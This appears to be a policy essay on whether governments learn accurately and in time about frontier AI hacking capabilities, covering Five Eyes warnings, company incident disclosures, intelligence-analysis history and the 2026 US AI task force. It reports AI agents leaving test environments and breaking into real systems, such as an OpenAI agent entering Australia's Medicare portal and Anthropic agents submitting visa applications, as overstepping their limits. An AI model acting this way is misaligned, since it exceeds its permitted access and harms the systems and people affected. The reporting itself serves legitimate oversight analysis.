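On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) states, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The five partners' cyber agencies had issued joint warnings before, including one in 2023 about Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure. But an intelligence veteran writing in The Cipher Brief could recall no earlier joint public warning from the partners, and took the decision to issue this one as a signal.

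The statement gives no probability and does not say exactly what will happen within months, so it can't be scored strictly. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking models would be widely available within the year, and noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. The agencies hardly needed them, because models that anyone can download had been running six to eight months behind the best American ones. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so a public equivalent could be expected between October and December. On CyberScoop's reading, the warning was about right. If anything, its timeline was slightly too long, since Kimi K3 had completed a whole simulated break-in by July.

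At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had needed only hours to break into nearly every classified system the government has. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA. It caused more alarm and spread quickly online, sometimes as if the NSA had confirmed a real intrusion.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a weaker version. The official said that the intelligence agencies had been testing their own systems with Anthropic's help, and that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who had quoted Warner, also said that people on social media had dropped the context. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that Warner had been arguing for faster testing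 of models before release.

Specialists at the security research firm IANS thought the claim overstated, according to its *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams pointed out that an attacker first has to get onto a classified network, which is very hard. Adrian Sanabria said all the evidence so far showed Mythos needing an expert to direct it. Williams's point still holds, but Sanabria's was already doubtful because Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range without help in April. That network was weakly defended and had a planted route through it. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy weakened Sanabria's point further.

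The official's version is more credible because it is more specific and Warner was repeating a briefing from memory. Neither can be checked, because the NSA declined to comment. But even the weaker version shows that cooperation can give a government information no outsider could, in this case how Mythos would perform against the NSA's own classified systems.

### What governments heard late

Companies usually learn about an accident first, and they decide whom to tell. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу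 за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* report, describes it as one of several cases that year in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked real systems, including American government portals.

Much of what the public knows about such cases comes from the companies' own reports. By mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. The companies deserve credit for publishing, but they chose the timing and the details, and outsiders can't tell how many cases they left out. Companies also have a reason to stay quiet, because publishing incidents may make them look more dangerous than companies that publish none.

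Companies have also been the first to say how dangerous their models are. In August OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest rating for hacking ability. A model qualifies for that rating if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review by September, and AISI published its evidence in December. The companies also told the NSA how fast their models were improving at codebreaking.

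Companies may tell officials sooner in private. Anthropic, for example, had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos by April, but outsiders cannot date most such conversations. The Medicare case is clearer because the Australian government said when it was told.

### How reliable is voluntary access?

A company that wants a government's help can be very forthcoming. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of Astra "productive". AISI got versions of the models with their safeguards removed, which customers could not buy. A willing company can also point out problems that officials would not have thought to ask about, help that the inspectors who visited Iran in 1992 did not have.

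But the government probably learns least about the companies that most need watching. At a meeting in August, officials told a handful of technology firms that the government would not publish its framework for reviewing models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for review because they did not know what it involved. OpenAI disclosed two more security breaches within hours of the meeting.

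Washington has also given companies a reason to withhold information. Anthropic told officials about the 50 extra organisations that had Mythos, Amazon told them about the flaw in Fable 5, and Anthropic soon had to withdraw its main product. Officials may have been right to worry about who had the model, but a company that finds a similar flaw in its own model now knows that reporting it could force a withdrawal. If reporting is more likely to lead to a shutdown than staying silent, a voluntary system will collect less bad news over time.

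Outsiders cannot check how good the American reviews are. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the concern that secrecy could hide corruption. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to the AI critic Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office refused in November to hand over key documents, despite an earlier agreement with the group.

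Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since companies could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the names of participating companies, the length of each review or the rules for deciding that a model is too dangerous. Britain has shown that a government can publish a good deal. AISI described how it ran Zero Energy and what went wrong, so that critics could judge the result.

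Even willing partners have limited time and staff. GPT-6 Astra took a median of about 43 hours per success on Zero Energy, so a dozen attempts run one after another would take about three weeks of the 30 days the executive order allows.

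## Does accurate knowledge reach the people who decide?

AISI's testers found in 2026 that the newest AI models could break into a hardened network. A finding like that changes what a government does only if someone with the power to act hears, understands and believes it.

### Who in a government knows?

In March 2025 the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, for an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. Buchanan was more cautious than the title suggests. He expected something close to AGI within about four years, but was not sure that AGI itself would arrive by then. When Klein asked what the government would do about lost jobs, Buchanan described early thinking but no settled plan.

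A LessWrong link to the interview, also titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, started an argument about whether a government can know that. One commenter thought the government clearly didn't know, because officials who really expected AGI would take drastic action at once. Another replied that "the government" is too large, diffuse and incoherent to know much beyond a few headlines. In this commenter's view, some people and teams, and perhaps some agencies, would understand the subject, while others would not know where to begin.

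The second commenter has the better case. Officials can accept a forecast and still disagree about what to do, so inaction is weak evidence of ignorance. But an adviser's private understanding is of little use if nobody acts on it, and the government can lose it when the adviser leaves. A third commenter noted that the interview described the previous administration, and that the new one was deliberately breaking with what its predecessor had learned.

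DeepSeek is a smaller example. Military personnel were downloading the company's code months before senior officials said that its abilities had surprised them.

### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They agreed that the chance of success was about 30%, but their report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on a number.

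Friedman and colleagues, who retell this story, also used their rounding test on 888,328 tournament forecasts to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are put in language vaguer than the official terms. They moved each forecast to the middle of the range that an expression covers. A phrase such as "we assess" means only that something is probably true, so it divides forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%, and a forecast of 98% becomes 75%. Confidence levels (low, moderate and high) make three groups, if readers treat them as probabilities, and the official list of terms such as "likely" makes seven. The researchers then compared Brier scores before and after rounding, averaging them within each of 380 questions so that thousands of forecasts on one popular question did not count as independent evidence.

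| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | Only "we assess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% worse | 3.6% worse | 9.9% worse |
| Trained people in groups | 0.9% worse | 11.0% worse | 30.1% worse |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |
| Everyone | 0.9% worse | 7.3% worse | 22.1% worse |

These losses are for the median question. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because their forecasts were the most accurate before rounding. If a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, her squared error is 0.0004, and rounding her forecast to 75% raises it to 0.0625.

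The seven official terms did little damage, which partly supports officials who prefer words to numbers. But important reports often use coarser language. The 2002 estimate on Iraq said "we assess" that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election printed a guide to fourteen probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them and gave confidence levels instead.

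The test also assumes that the reader knows which range each term covers, and Kennedy didn't. If an event has a 30% chance, someone who believes 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. The official term for 30% is "unlikely", which covers 20% to 45%, and rounding to the middle of that range barely changes the score. If Kennedy took "fair" to mean 70%, his expected score was worse, at 0.37. The test measures the small loss from rounding but misses this larger loss from misunderstanding.

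In 2007 the National Intelligence Council defended expressing probabilities in words, saying that precise numbers would suggest more rigour than it intended. The tournament results count against this, because the volunteers' precise numbers did carry extra information. However, the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed, and nobody has shown that the difference between 60% and 70% means anything in a ten-year forecast about a new technology. Even if it doesn't, a range such as "20% to 40%" would have given Kennedy more information than "fair". He would have known the odds, though he might still have gone ahead, since a president can reasonably take a 30% chance if he wants the result enough.

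### Evidence that leaders doubted

Leaders can also understand a report and still reject it. When American scientists concluded in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson was among the doubters. Some officials preferred to think that a Soviet reactor had blown up. A panel led by Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, reviewed the data with Oppenheimer and others and agreed that it was a bomb. President Truman still called it an "atomic explosion" rather than a bomb in his announcement. In January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter he was not convinced that the Russians had a working bomb, although his White House had announced two more Soviet tests in 1951.

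The agencies had told officials that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1950, and this mistake made the later, correct finding harder to believe. Suppose the fallout readings were twenty times as likely after a bomb as after anything else. If the agencies' estimate had led an official to give a test by September 1949 a 5% chance, Bayes's rule would raise the probability to only 51%. An official who had started at 30% should reach 90%.

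The doubts did little harm in this case. Truman announced the Soviet test within four weeks of the first high reading, and in January 1950 he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. Several laboratories could measure the physical samples, and officials already respected the scientists on the panel. This gave him enough to act on, and it was harder to dismiss than a spy's report would have been.

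President Roosevelt was unhappy with what the armed forces told him and tended to disbelieve the State Department's political and economic reporting, according to *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic's study of the CIA's early forecasters. In 1941 he set up a new office, the forerunner of the CIA, to collect and analyse information. The office recruited the historian Sherman Kent, who later ran the CIA's estimates for fifteen years and insisted on keeping them neutral. Scoblic credits him with giving the estimators some independence from Washington politics, though their forecasts were often wrong.

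### Analysts under pressure

In March 2025 President Trump invoked a wartime law from 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He said Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In April the National Intelligence Council assessed that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed and thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

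Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, who was then Director of National Intelligence, had asked analysts to rewrite parts of the assessment so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The main conclusion did not change. The government released the assessment in early May in response to a freedom-of-information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

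Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and her aides accused the two officials of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. A new director may choose her own senior staff, and the timing of the dismissals does not prove her motive, but analysts elsewhere in the agencies could still have drawn the conclusion Himes described.

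That August, Gabbard announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the Council that wrote the long-range *Global Trends* reports. Her office said a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards to push a political agenda against the president's priorities. It did not publish the draft with the accusation, so outsiders could not check the claim. Defenders of the series can point to the 2008 edition, which warned that a new respiratory disease might cause a pandemic by 2025 and named China as one place it might start. One good warning in a long list of possible dangers is weak evidence of skill, but the group's main job was to make officials consider such dangers.

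Critics writing in Just Security saw a wider shift in these years, away from analytic independence and towards supporting the president's claims. They conceded that some of the changes might be normal for a new administration.

Pressure to please leaders makes welcome reports less reliable, even when most analysts stay honest. Suppose a foreign weapons programme has a 50% chance of being real, analysts judge correctly 80% of the time, and the president would like to hear that there is no programme. If analysts report what they find, a report of "no programme" is right 80% of the time. If fear leads them to change half of their unwelcome findings into welcome ones, it is right only 60% of the time. Reports that the programme is real are still right 80% of the time, but the president receives half as many.

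### The intelligence chief as AI policymaker

The Director of National Intelligence is the president's principal intelligence adviser and is responsible for the President's Daily Brief, according to The Fulcrum's *How a director of national intelligence helps a president*. The article, by a former White House intelligence official, describes telling truth to power as the essence of the job. Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also led AI policy as chair of the Super Intelligence Force.

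The arrangement shortens the path from assessment to decision. Before it, warnings about AI reached the White House by unusual routes. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's point of contact for concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Bessent also warned the president's chief of staff about the danger Mythos posed to banks. He was useful in this role because companies trusted him, which might not have been true of another Treasury secretary. Executive Order 14409 gave the security agencies the main role in testing, and Clayton oversees them. He can now take their results to the president and recommend a response in the same conversation. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that he had received mostly positive reviews in Washington two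 weeks into the job.

But Clayton had taken a side before he got the job. In September he argued on television against a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

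These views are defensible, but they depend on facts that his own analysts have to estimate, such as how far behind China is and whether it would slow down too. An estimate that China was years behind would weaken their chief's case against a pause. The US Air Force had a similar conflict of interest when it estimated Soviet missile numbers in 1960.

In September, President Trump called the fear that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). An adviser with contrary evidence would need some independence to press it. *Estimating the estimators*, an essay on a website about intelligence history, doubts that Clayton has enough, because he did not feel able to tell Congress at his confirmation hearing who had won the 2020 election. The concern is fair, though a nominee who dodges a question in public may be franker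 in private. Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* reports that Clayton has also told lawmakers that AI is both an opportunity and a threat.

The director's limited powers make it harder for him to impose one view on the agencies, although critics usually treat those limits as a weakness of the office. At the same hearing, he compared his office to a board of directors that coordinates the agencies and settles their disputes, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he only partly controls their budgets and that the NSA remains within the Pentagon. Agencies can also dissent in a formal estimate, as the State Department's bureau did over Iraq, but that safeguard works only if the Council still has the staff and confidence to write estimates on AI.

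The civilian testers at CAISI, now renamed CAISSI, face the same trade-off. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

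### What the task force has to deliver

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations to the president (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They are therefore due by about 12 February 2027. The companies that signed September's voluntary accord have deadlines before then, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

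| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | AI companies | Internal teams and outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 January 2027 | AI companies | First meeting of an independent committee to oversee those teams and judge compliance with the accord |
| About 12 February 2027 | The task force | Recommendations to the president |

The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says that David Sacks will lead the study. Sacks is an insider, but he doesn't work for Clayton, and KUNR reports that he has backed the idea of a slowdown. His report could therefore give the president a second opinion if it arrives before the recommendations.

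Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton said the task force is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.
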